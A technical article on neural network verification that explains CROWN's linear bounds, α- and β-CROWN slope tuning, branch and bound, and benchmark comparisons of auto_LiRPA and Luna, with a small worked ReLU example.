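# CROWN linear bounds in neural network verification, and whether tighter subproblems in branch and bound are worth their cost

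## The verification problem and the search that solves it

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a stated property on every input in some set. For an image classifier, the usual property is robustness, which means that no small change to a given picture changes the label. For a controller, it may be a safety rule. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One rule was that the system must never report a clear path when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. Testing cannot prove that a network obeys such a rule, because the inputs form a continuum and each test covers a single point.

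CROWN, published in 2018, produces such proofs with little computation. It replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with one straight line above it and another below, then carries those lines back to the input. This gives a guaranteed but often pessimistic estimate of the worst output. When the estimate is too pessimistic to settle whether the property holds, a verifier can divide the problem into parts and estimate each part again, a search known as branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2026, works this way and adds an exact integer program for smaller networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

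### One number to minimise

In a feed-forward network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant to get its pre-activation $z$. An activation function then turns $z$ into the value $h$ passed to the next layer. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $h = \max(z, 0)$. A ReLU neuron is in the active phase when $z$ is positive, so that $h = z$, and in the inactive phase when $z$ is negative, so that $h = 0$. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions. For example, *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a network with three ReLUs whose output is exactly the larger of its two inputs.

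To pose the verification problem, write the property as a function $f$ of the input that is non-negative wherever the property holds. For a classifier, $f$ is the score of the right class minus the score of a rival, and the name for it is the margin. The verifier has to decide whether

$$f^\star = \min_{x \in C} f(x)$$

is non-negative. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, state the problem in this form, with $C$ a ball of some radius around a nominal input. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, the ball is a box. A classifier with ten classes gives nine such problems, one per rival. More complicated specifications reduce to the same shape: Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show how to fold any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs into extra layers at the end of the network,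 so that the sign of a single output settles the question.

Only the sign of $f^\star$ matters, so verifiers usually bound it from below and above instead of computing it. A lower bound provably does not exceed $f^\star$. If it is non-negative, the property holds. An upper bound is the value of $f$ at some allowed input. If it is negative, that input is a counterexample. A negative lower bound and a positive upper bound, such as $-0.3$ and $0.2$, leave the property undecided. Adversarial attacks, which reduce $f$ step by step from some starting input, supply only upper bounds. They often stop in a local minimum far from the global minimum, so failing to find a counterexample does not prove the property.

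A verifier is sound if it never gives a wrong answer, and complete if it always gives an answer when it has enough time. Usage varies a little, and Bunel and colleagues call a method unsound if it can only refute. CROWN alone is sound but incomplete. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that even a complete verifier resolves only some of its queries under a time limit, though a longer limit lets it resolve more. In 2026 the competition awarded 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout, and deducted 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers ran every submitted counterexample through the same reference software and allowed no tolerance on the input constraints.

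Verifiers are called sound because of proofs about the network as a function of real numbers, but a deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where precision and the order of operations change results. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that only a particular computing environment triggers, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed versions correctly. This seriously limits what any certificate means, but it does not obviously favour one bounding method over another, because they all bound the same idealised function.

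### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between $-1$ and $1$, and three ReLU neurons with pre-activations

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_3 = x_1 + 1,$$

and outputs $h_i = \max(z_i, 0)$. Property A has the margin $f_A = h_1 + h_2 - h_3 + 1$. Property B has the margin $f_B = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2$.

Since $x_1$ is at least $-1$, $z_3$ is never negative, so $h_3$ is $x_1 + 1$ and $f_A$ simplifies to $h_1 + h_2 - x_1$. The pre-activations of the other two neurons can be positive or negative. They change sign along the diagonals of the input square, which divide it into four triangles, and both margins are linear on each triangle.

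| Active neurons among 1 and 2 | Region | $f_A$ | Least $f_A$ | $f_B$ | Least $f_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | $-x_1 \le x_2 \le x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 | $2.5 - 2x_1$ | 0.5 |
| 1 only | $-x_2 \le x_1 \le x_2$ | $x_2$ | 0 | $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5 |
| 2 only | $x_2 \le x_1 \le -x_2$ | $-x_2$ | 0 | $2.5 - x_1 + x_2$ | 0.5 |
| neither | $x_1 \le x_2 \le -x_1$ | $-x_1$ | 0 | $2.5$ | 2.5 |

In every row, $f_A$ equals the larger of the absolute values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so its minimum is 0, reached only at the origin. The minimum of $f_B$ is 0.5, reached all along the edge $x_1 = 1$. Both properties hold, but A has zero margin, so any lower bound below the true minimum will fail to prove it.

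### Phases, and why the problem is hard

Four cases are easy to list, but $n$ ReLUs of unknown phase can produce $2^n$ cases, so a verifier first tries to reduce $n$. For each neuron, it computes intermediate bounds, an interval $[l, u]$ that is certain to contain the pre-activation for every allowed input. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is always active, and if $u \le 0$, it is always inactive. In either case the neuron is stable, and its ReLU is a linear function. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable. In the small network, the intervals are $[-2, 2]$ for $z_1$ and $z_2$, which are unstable, and $[0, 2]$ for $z_3$, which is stable.

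The count of unstable neurons says far more about difficulty than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues timed two classifiers of handwritten digits with identical architecture, 4,804 ReLUs each, and different training. One had 121 unstable neurons on average and took 3.5 seconds per image. The other had 546 and took 136 seconds. (It also had more rival labels that quick bounds could not rule out, which accounts for some of the difference.)

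Exponential running time seems unavoidable in the worst case. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Katz and colleagues announced this result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

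The hardness half of the proof encodes a logical formula as a network, which requires inputs that behave like truth values. The original component meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 failed to do so. Sälzer and Lange's replacement computes $\max(0, \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0, x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$, which is zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The other half needs a short certificate that a counterexample exists. Katz and colleagues used the input itself but did not show that it can be written with few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the phases of the ReLUs. Once every phase is known, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time.

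The difficulty therefore lies entirely in the ReLU phases, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. Restricting the network's shape does not make the problem easy. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for deep networks only four neurons wide.

Phases also give an exact formulation that off-the-shelf software can handle. Attach to each unstable neuron a variable $a$ that must equal 0 or 1, and replace $h = \max(z, 0)$ with

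$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

If $a = 0$, the constraints $h \ge 0$ and $h \le ua$ force $h = 0$. If $a = 1$, the constraints $h \ge z$ and $h \le z - l(1-a)$ force $h = z$. For neuron 1 of the small network, the upper constraints are $h_1 \le 2a_1$ and $h_1 \le z_1 + 2(1 - a_1)$. Everything is linear except the requirement that $a$ be 0 or 1, so this is a mixed-integer program (MIP), and a solver can find $f^\star$ exactly. Letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1 gives an ordinary linear program, whose minimum is a lower bound on $f^\star$.

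$l$ and $u$ appear as coefficients here, so even an exact method needs good intermediate bounds to be fast. When Tjeng and colleagues computed those bounds over all valid images instead of the small region around the test image, the mean solving time on one classifier rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the mean number of nodes in the search tree rose from about 2 to about 650.

### Branch and bound

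A general branch and bound procedure produces that search tree. Bunel and colleagues observed that several specialised verifiers, including Reluplex, run the same loop with different components. The loop keeps a list of subproblems, or nodes, which starts with only the original problem. Each later node restricts the original problem to part of the input region or to chosen phases for some neurons.

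1. Take a node and compute a lower bound on $f$ over it. Evaluate $f$ at some input in the node to get an upper bound.
2. If the upper bound is negative, stop, because that input is a counterexample. If the lower bound is non-negative, discard the node, because it cannot contain one.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron or an input coordinate.
4. Split the node in two, with the neuron active in one half and inactive in the other, or with the coordinate's range cut at the midpoint. Put both halves on the list and go back to step 1.

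If the list runs empty, the property holds.

The loop can verify property B even with the crudest bounding method, interval arithmetic, which takes the worst case of each term separately. At the root, $h_1$ and $h_2$ can each reach 2, so the lower bound is $2.5 - 2 - 2 = -1.5$. The value of $f_B$ at the centre of the square is 2.5. These two numbers don't settle whether the property holds, so the search splits neuron 1. Where neuron 1 is inactive, $h_1 = 0$ and the bound rises to 0.5, which closes the node. Where it is active, the bound is still $-1.5$, so the search splits neuron 2 there. With neuron 2 inactive, the bound is again 0.5. With both neurons active, no unstable neuron remains, and $f_B$ is exactly $2.5 - 2x_1$, whose minimum is 0.5. The search took five nodes and did not need to split neuron 2 in the branch where neuron 1 is inactive.

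Property A is harder to verify. In the node where both neurons are active, $f_A$ equals $x_1$, whose minimum over the whole square is $-1$. The bound rises to 0 only with both split constraints, $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \ge 0$, which together force $x_1 \ge 0$. A linear program can include these constraints directly. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a plain pass of linear bounds cannot use them. β-CROWN brings them into the bound through a multiplier, β.

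Splitting the input avoids that difficulty, because a smaller box is still a box and every interval inside the network can shrink with it. But splitting the input can also fail. On the box where both inputs lie between 0 and $r$, interval arithmetic gives $f_A \ge -r$. This bound is negative for every $r > 0$, so the list never empties.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats good branching rules, which choose the splits, as essential to efficient verification. On a set of 20 aircraft problems, Bunel and colleagues needed about a tenth as many nodes when they split the coordinate with the best estimated improvement as when they always halved the longest side. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, like these. An image has hundreds of coordinates or more, and halving the range of one changes little, so verifiers of image classifiers mostly split neurons.

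### What a node costs

Without a lower bound, the search could not discard any branches and would have to list every pattern of phases. The verifier therefore computes a bound at every node, and total time is roughly the number of nodes multiplied by the average time per node. Tighter bounds reduce the number of nodes but increase the time spent on each. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the usual compromise, in which verifiers tighten bounds after each split to slow the growth of a tree that can grow exponentially.

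Bunel and colleagues measured both factors, and their results point in two directions. On the aircraft networks an older verifier, Planet, spent about 1.5 milliseconds per node. Their own reluBaB used the same relaxation and the same kind of split, but it solved fresh linear programs at each node to recompute all the intermediate bounds, which took 1.69 seconds. That is more than a thousand times as long per node, and reluBaB still solved far more problems in the time allowed. (The two programs call different linear solvers, so the ratio is only indicative.)

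The order changed on larger digit classifiers, where reluBaB failed to solve even one of the easy problems within 100 seconds. BaBSR did best, using loose intermediate bounds and a quickly computed score to choose the neuron to branch on. Planet also processes each node quickly but has no such score, and it too solved none of the easy problems. This suggests that BaBSR's branching rule contributed at least as much to its results as its loose bounds did. Bunel and colleagues likewise concluded that when computing time is limited, a good branching strategy may help more than a tighter relaxation.

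Those experiments ran on one processor core. Graphics processors have since made loose bounds much faster to compute. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report bounding tens of thousands of subdomains at once in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The tighter methods have also improved, and their proponents argue that a good enough bound makes most of those subdomains unnecessary. The question is whether a verifier should use a fixed amount of computing time to bound many nodes loosely or few nodes tightly.

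## How CROWN bounds a network with straight lines

CROWN is the standard way to bound many nodes quickly. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). It relies on the fact that a linear function is easy to minimise over a box. If a linear function never exceeds $f$ on the allowed inputs, its minimum over those inputs is a lower bound on $f^\star$ that takes almost no computation to find. The hard part is finding such a function for a network full of ReLUs.

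### Two lines for each neuron

For an unstable neuron, whose pre-activation $z$ lies in $[l, u]$, CROWN uses

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(z, 0) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, and it stays above the graph because the ReLU is convex. Any other straight line that stays above the ReLU is at least as high at every point on $[l, u]$, so this line is the tightest straight-line upper bound.

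The lower line, $\alpha z$, passes through the origin. Every slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, because $\alpha z$ is then at most 0 for negative $z$ and at most $z$ for positive $z$. No slope is tightest for every $z$. Slope 0 matches the ReLU exactly for negative $z$ but falls furthest below it for positive $z$, while slope 1 does the opposite.

Zhang and colleagues settle the matter with a fixed rule: $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$, and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. This minimises the area between the two lines, which works out as

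$$\tfrac12 (u - l)\,\bigl(u - \alpha (u + l)\bigr).$$

The area is linear in $\alpha$, so it is smallest at $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, depending on the sign of $u + l$. With $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, slope 1 gives an area of 2 and slope 0 gives an area of 6. Neurons 1 and 2 of the small network have $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so every slope gives an area of 4, and the rule gives slope 1. The upper line for both neurons is $z/2 + 1$.

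### From the output back to the input

Suppose the verifier has a bound in terms of the outputs of some layer,

$$f \;\ge\; \sum_i a_i h_i + c.$$

At the last hidden layer this holds with equality, because $f$ is a weighted sum of that layer's outputs. The next step is to get rid of the $h_i$, and the sign of each coefficient determines how. If $a_i$ is positive, the term $a_i h_i$ is smallest when $h_i$ is smallest, so a lower bound on $f$ needs the lower line. If $a_i$ is negative, the term is smallest when $h_i$ is largest, and the bound needs the upper line:

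$$a_i h_i \ge a_i \alpha_i z_i \;\; (a_i \ge 0), \qquad a_i h_i \ge a_i\,\frac{u_i (z_i - l_i)}{u_i - l_i} \;\; (a_i < 0).$$

The bound is now linear in the pre-activations $z_i$. These are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs plus constants, so substituting them is exact. The result has the same form as before, one layer closer to the input, and the procedure repeats until only the input is left:

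$$f(x) \;\ge\; w \cdot x + d \qquad \text{for every } x \in C.$$

Minimising the right-hand side over a box takes one comparison per coordinate. The minimum occurs with $x_j$ at its smallest allowed value where $w_j$ is positive and at its largest where $w_j$ is negative. The minimum over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a point $x_0$ in the $p$-norm is $w \cdot x_0 + d - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, $\lVert w \rVert_q$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

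Property B shows the procedure at its shortest. The margin is $f_B = 2.5 - h_1 - h_2$, both coefficients are negative, and both neurons take the upper line:

$$f_B \;\ge\; 2.5 - \left(\tfrac{z_1}{2} + 1\right) - \left(\tfrac{z_2}{2} + 1\right) = 0.5 - x_1.$$

The minimum of CROWN's lower bound over the square is $-0.5$, compared with $-1.5$ from interval arithmetic at the same node. CROWN's bound is tighter because it writes both neurons in terms of the inputs, so $x_2$, which enters one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign, cancels. The true minimum is $0.5$, so the bound is still too low by 1 and doesn't prove the property without splitting.

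Verifiers treat the margin as a single function because it allows the same cancellation. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) contains an example with the same first two neurons on the same square. A second layer computes $s = h_1 + h_2$ and $t = h_1 - h_2$ and applies a ReLU to each. The two scores are $y_1 = \max(s,0) + \max(t,0) + 1$ and $y_2 = \max(t,0)$, and the task is to prove that $y_1$ always exceeds $y_2$. Bounding the scores separately gives $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 2$, which only shows that $y_1 - y_2 \ge -1$. If the verifier bounds $y_1 - y_2$ instead, $\max(t,0)$ cancels before it is relaxed. This leaves $\max(s,0) + 1$, which is at least 1, so $y_1$ always exceeds $y_2$.

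### Intermediate bounds and what they cost

CROWN needs lower and upper bounds $l$ and $u$ on every neuron's pre-activation, since they define the lines. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives these bounds exactly when the input region is a box. For a deeper neuron, CROWN treats the pre-activation as the network's output and runs a backward pass from there to compute both bounds. In the example of Singh and colleagues, the upper lines give $s \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4, and the true maximum is 2.

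The verifier has to work forward through the network, and at each layer it runs a backward pass to the input. A network of $m$ layers therefore needs about $m^2/2$ single-layer steps. With $n$ neurons per layer, a backward pass for a whole layer carries an $n \times n$ matrix of coefficients, and each step multiplies it by another matrix, which takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. Zhang and colleagues put the total at $O(m^2 n^3)$. The last pass, for a single margin, carries one row instead of $n$, so nearly all the time in a deep network goes into intermediate bounds.

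CROWN runs in polynomial time and is fast in practice. Zhang and colleagues certified networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Deeper and wider networks still take more time and memory, and memory can become the limit first because the method needs a coefficient matrix between pairs of layers. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) needed more than 12 GB of memory to run CROWN on a single small colour image with a four-layer convolutional network.

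One way to economise is to take the intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic and use CROWN only for the final pass. Lyu and colleagues timed the options on a digit classifier, using one graphics card:

| Intermediate bounds | Final bound | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| interval arithmetic | interval arithmetic | 0.006 |
| interval arithmetic | CROWN | 0.011 |
| CROWN | CROWN | 0.25 |

The final pass adds little time. The intermediate passes make the whole computation more than twenty times slower, but they make every line in the network tighter. Lyu and colleagues tried a compromise that carries linear bounds forward from the input and goes back only one layer each time. Its running time grows in proportion to depth, not depth squared. On the same classifier, it took 0.027 seconds and gave bounds tighter than those from intervals but looser than those from full CROWN.

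In every variant, a pass consists of matrix multiplications and a choice between two lines at each neuron. Graphics processors are built for this kind of work, and the computation resembles the backward pass that trains a network. Nodes in the branch and bound search tree share all the network's weights and differ only in their intervals and slopes, so a verifier can bound many of them in one batch, which is hard to do with a general linear programming solver.

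### Interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin and DeepPoly

Several groups developed similar methods at about the same time. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced Fast-Lin in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, a few months before the CROWN paper, and the two papers share several authors. Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, $u/(u-l)$. On small networks, it certified a radius two to three times smaller than the exact one from Reluplex, but ran more than 10,000 times faster. CROWN lets the lower slope vary, which raised the certified radius by 19 to 26 percent on two larger networks and roughly doubled the computing time. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues developed from work in program analysis, uses the same lines and area rule as CROWN, except that it takes slope 0 at a tie. Singh and colleagues also made their bounds sound under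 floating-point rounding, which most later tools do not attempt.

Interval arithmetic also bounds an unstable ReLU between two lines, both horizontal, with the lower at height 0 and the upper at height $u$. CROWN's upper line is never higher than $u$ on the interval, and its lower line is the same as interval arithmetic's when its slope is 0. CROWN with slope 0 at every unstable neuron is therefore never looser than interval arithmetic, as Lyu and colleagues prove.

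The area rule has no such guarantee, because a line of slope 1 drops below 0 for negative $z$. Lyu and colleagues measured the average lower bound on the margins of an image classifier trained to have good interval bounds. Interval arithmetic gave 2.13. A CROWN final pass with the area rule gave $-12.0$, and the share of images without a certificate rose from 70 to 86 percent. Setting the slopes to 0 brought the average back to 2.15. On a classifier with ordinary training, the area rule was usually tighter than slope 0. A static rule that works well on one network can do badly on another, and property A shows that the right slope also depends on the property being verified.

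### Choosing the slopes for the property at hand

The margin of property A simplifies to $f_A = h_1 + h_2 - x_1$. Neurons 1 and 2 have positive coefficients and take their lower lines:

$$f_A \;\ge\; \alpha_1 (x_1 + x_2) + \alpha_2 (x_1 - x_2) - x_1 = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 1)\,x_1 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x_2.$$

Over the square, the minimum of the right-hand side is

$$-\,|\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 1| \;-\; |\alpha_1 - \alpha_2|.$$

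| Slopes | Where they come from | Linear function | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 1$ | CROWN's rule at a tie | $x_1$ | $-1$ |
| $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0$ | DeepPoly's rule at a tie | $-x_1$ | $-1$ |
| $\alpha_1 = 1,\ \alpha_2 = 0$ | one of each | $x_2$ | $-1$ |
| $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0.5$ | Fast-Lin | $0$ | $0$ |

Both ways of breaking the tie give a bound of $-1$, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With slopes of 0.5 the bound is 0, the exact minimum, so a single backward pass proves the property without splitting. The area between the lines is 4 for every slope, so it cannot be used to choose among them.

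Fast-Lin's older rule wins here only because of the particular margin being bounded. For a lower bound on $s = h_1 + h_2$, the deeper pre-activation in the example of Singh and colleagues, slopes of 0 give the exact minimum, 0. Slopes of 0.5 give $x_1$, whose minimum is $-1$, and slopes of 1 give $2x_1$, whose minimum is $-2$. The neurons and their intervals are the same as in property A, but the best slopes are different, so no rule that uses only $l$ and $u$ can choose the best slopes in both cases.

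Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, draw the natural conclusion and treat the slopes as variables. Every choice in $[0, 1]$ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the choice that gives the highest one:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \; \min_{x \in C} \; L(x, \alpha),$$

where $L(x, \alpha)$ is the linear function that the backward pass produces. This is α-CROWN. The inner minimum has the closed form given above, and the outer maximum is a job for gradient ascent:

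1. Run CROWN with slopes from the area rule.
2. Compute the gradient of the lower bound with respect to every slope.
3. Move each slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and return any slope that leaves $[0, 1]$ to the nearest end.
4. Run CROWN again with the new slopes, and repeat for a set number of steps.

For property A, the search starts at slopes of 1, where the bound is $-1$ and its gradient in each slope is $-1$. Each step of 0.1 raises the bound by 0.2, so it reaches 0 after five steps, when the slopes are 0.5. With steps of 0.2, the slopes would end up alternating between 0.6 and 0.4 and the bound would stay at $-0.2$, so implementations shrink the step as they go. Because property A has zero margin, only slopes of exactly 0.5 prove it. If the margin were 0.1, any common slope between 0.45 and 0.55 would prove it.

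In this network the bound is a concave function of the slopes, and ascent with shrinking steps finds the best ones. In deeper networks the slopes of different layers multiply each other, so the bound is no longer concave and the search can stop at a local optimum. The resulting bound may be looser than the best possible one, but every bound found during the search is sound, so the verifier can stop at any step and keep the best bound so far.

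### What tuning can change and what it cannot

Each backward pass can have slopes of its own. The example of $s$ shows why this helps: the passes that bound deeper neurons and the pass that bounds the margin may need different slopes at the same neuron. If CROWN's tie rule sets the slopes for $s$, its interval comes out as $[-2, 3]$ and the neuron looks unstable, although $s$ is never negative. With slopes of 0 the interval is $[0, 3]$, the neuron is stable, and its ReLU needs no relaxation. (A tool that also keeps interval bounds would notice this anyway, but in larger networks such cases are rarely so clean.)

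Tuned intermediate bounds give α-CROWN an advantage over a linear program. For each unstable neuron, the linear program can keep both $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$ together with the upper line, while α-CROWN uses only one lower line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 result of Salman and colleagues that the two approaches are closely related. When the intermediate bounds are fixed, the slopes correspond to the dual variables of the linear program, and the best slopes give the same bound as the program. But the linear program has to treat $l$ and $u$ as constants, since making them variables would make it nonlinear. α-CROWN computes them with backward passes, so the gradient of the final bound also flows through them.

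Xu, Zhang and colleagues plotted the effect on one problem. With its starting slopes, CROWN gave a much looser bound than the linear program built on the same intervals. Gradient ascent soon made CROWN's bound tighter than the linear program's, because it also tightened the intervals. When they rebuilt the linear program with the improved intervals, its bound was again slightly tighter than α-CROWN's. This suggests that most of the gain came from the intervals, and that gradient ascent stopped a little short of the best slopes. They say α-CROWN takes one or two orders of magnitude less time than a linear program.

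The values of $l$ and $u$ determine the upper line, so earlier slopes can change it only by narrowing the interval. In Property B, both coefficients are negative, so the calculation uses only the upper lines. The intervals $[-2, 2]$ are already exact, so the bound is $-0.5$ for every choice of slopes.

Tuning also treats each neuron separately. A line for neuron 1 involves only $z_1$, so it cannot express that $h_1$ and $h_2$ never reach 2 together. This kind of gap limits all methods that relax neurons one by one. Split constraints still need a separate multiplier, β, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Beta-CROWN*.

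### Current implementations

The most widely used implementation is auto_LiRPA, a Python library. Earlier programs contained formulas derived by hand for one architecture at a time. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, replaced these with a procedure for any computational graph, which represents a network as elementary operations connected by arrows that show where values flow. Each type of operation has its own rule for passing linear bounds back to its inputs. The library starts at the output and processes an operation only after everything that depends on it. When a value feeds several later operations, as in a network with skip connections, the library adds the coefficients from all the paths. The design closely follows automatic differentiation, and the bounds are differentiable, which makes them convenient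 to tune by gradient.

auto_LiRPA computes the bounds inside α,β-CROWN and handles convolutional, recurrent and Transformer networks, according to the developers' entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). It also covers activations such as sigmoid and tanh, which need different lines. The graph can include more than a neural network. Li, Zhong and colleagues use auto_LiRPA on control problems in which one graph contains a learned controller, the equations of the system it steers, and a function meant to prove stability.

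*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents an alternative written in C++. Luna runs interval arithmetic first and starts a CROWN pass for an intermediate layer only if unstable neurons make one necessary. It then tunes the slopes of all passes together, with the final bound as the only objective. The optimiser may therefore loosen an intermediate interval when doing so temporarily improves the final bound. Looser intervals make more neurons unstable in later layers, so the loss of precision can compound. To prevent this, Luna never uses an interval worse than the best it has found so far, but it lets the gradient through as if that restriction did not exist. Without that gradient, the slopes behind a temporarily loose interval could not recover.

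LeCates and Wu compared the two tools on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets of the 2025 competition, with 20 steps of α-CROWN each. The table gives some of the results from an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Width is the average distance between the lower and upper bounds on the outputs, so smaller is better.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Width, Luna | Width, auto_LiRPA | Seconds, Luna | Seconds, auto_LiRPA |
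|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 18.82 | 18.82 | 2.27 | 8.38 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 863.74 | 879.27 | 3.94 | 13.06 |
| Controller approximation (LinearizeNN) | 203,000 | 43.44 | 48.35 | 4.95 | 11.92 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 4.23 | 4.23 | 13.32 | 25.37 |
| Lattice networks (TLL Verify Bench) | 17,000 to 67 million | 293.12 | 303.24 | 14.45 | 21.22 |

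The bounds are mostly close. The largest difference is on the controller networks, where Luna's bounds are about 10 percent narrower, while auto_LiRPA's are very slightly narrower on one image benchmark. The two programs run nominally the same algorithm, so these differences come from details such as how they treat intermediate intervals and which local optimum each search reaches. Average width does not show how many more properties a verifier would prove, and Luna was not yet part of a complete verifier when LeCates and Wu published.

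On the image classifiers, both tools finished all 200 problems on a GPU within the limit of 300 seconds per problem. On 40 CPU cores without a GPU, Luna finished 170 and auto_LiRPA finished 100. Small networks don't benefit from the GPU. Luna took 1.41 seconds per aircraft problem on the CPU cores and 3.94 seconds on the GPU.

Luna was faster on average in every benchmark, but start-up time accounts for much of its lead on small networks. On two tiny test networks, where the analysis takes almost no time, Luna needed 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA needed about 4.8, most of it spent loading Python and its libraries. A branch and bound search starts up once and then bounds thousands of nodes. The image classifiers are a better guide to bounding speed. On those, Luna took about half as long as auto_LiRPA on the GPU and a third as long on the CPU.

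## Why the bounds are loose

CROWN's lower bound can be below the true minimum for three reasons. A lower line's slope may be a poor choice for the property being verified. The intermediate bounds may be too wide, which loosens every line that depends on them. Each pair of lines also bounds one neuron as if it were independent of the others. α-CROWN can improve the slopes and tighten the intermediate bounds, but the third source of error remains as long as the verifier relaxes neurons one at a time.

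### The best relaxation of a single neuron

A verifier can avoid choosing a slope by keeping both extreme lower lines, slope 0 and slope 1. With the upper line they make three inequalities,

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l},$$

which confine the point $(z, h)$ to a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. This triangle relaxation is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over $[l, u]$, so no convex relaxation of that neuron alone can be tighter. For neurons 1 and 2 of the small network the triangle has area 2. The region between CROWN's two lines has area 4, and the rectangle of interval arithmetic has area 8. The looser regions have an advantage in speed, as Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, point out: they give a bound in closed form, while the triangle needs an iterative solver.

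With a triangle for every unstable neuron, minimising $f$ becomes a linear program. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes CROWN as a greedy way to solve it. The backward pass picks a line at each neuron without considering the others. This does not loosen the bound where the coefficient is negative, because the triangle has only one upper side.

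Where the coefficient is positive, the best slopes recover whatever the greedy choice loses, so α-CROWN can match the linear program when the intermediate bounds are fixed. Wang and colleagues extend this result to subproblems with split constraints by tuning β as well. In the program's dual, $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$ each have a multiplier, and $\alpha$ is the multiplier of $h \ge z$ divided by the sum of the two. For property A, averaging these two inequalities at each neuron gives $h_1 \ge z_1/2$ and $h_2 \ge z_2/2$, so $h_1 + h_2 \ge x_1$ and $f_A \ge 0$. The linear program therefore reaches the true minimum, as slopes of 0.5 did, and CROWN's static rule gave a bound of $-1$ only because it chose the wrong slopes.

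### Two neurons that cannot both be large

Property B is different, because its bound uses only the upper lines. The linear program therefore does no better than CROWN:

| Method at the root | Largest $h_1 + h_2$ | Lower bound on $f_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | $-1.5$ |
| CROWN, any slopes | 3 | $-0.5$ |
| Triangle linear program | 3 | $-0.5$ |
| True network | 2 | $0.5$ |

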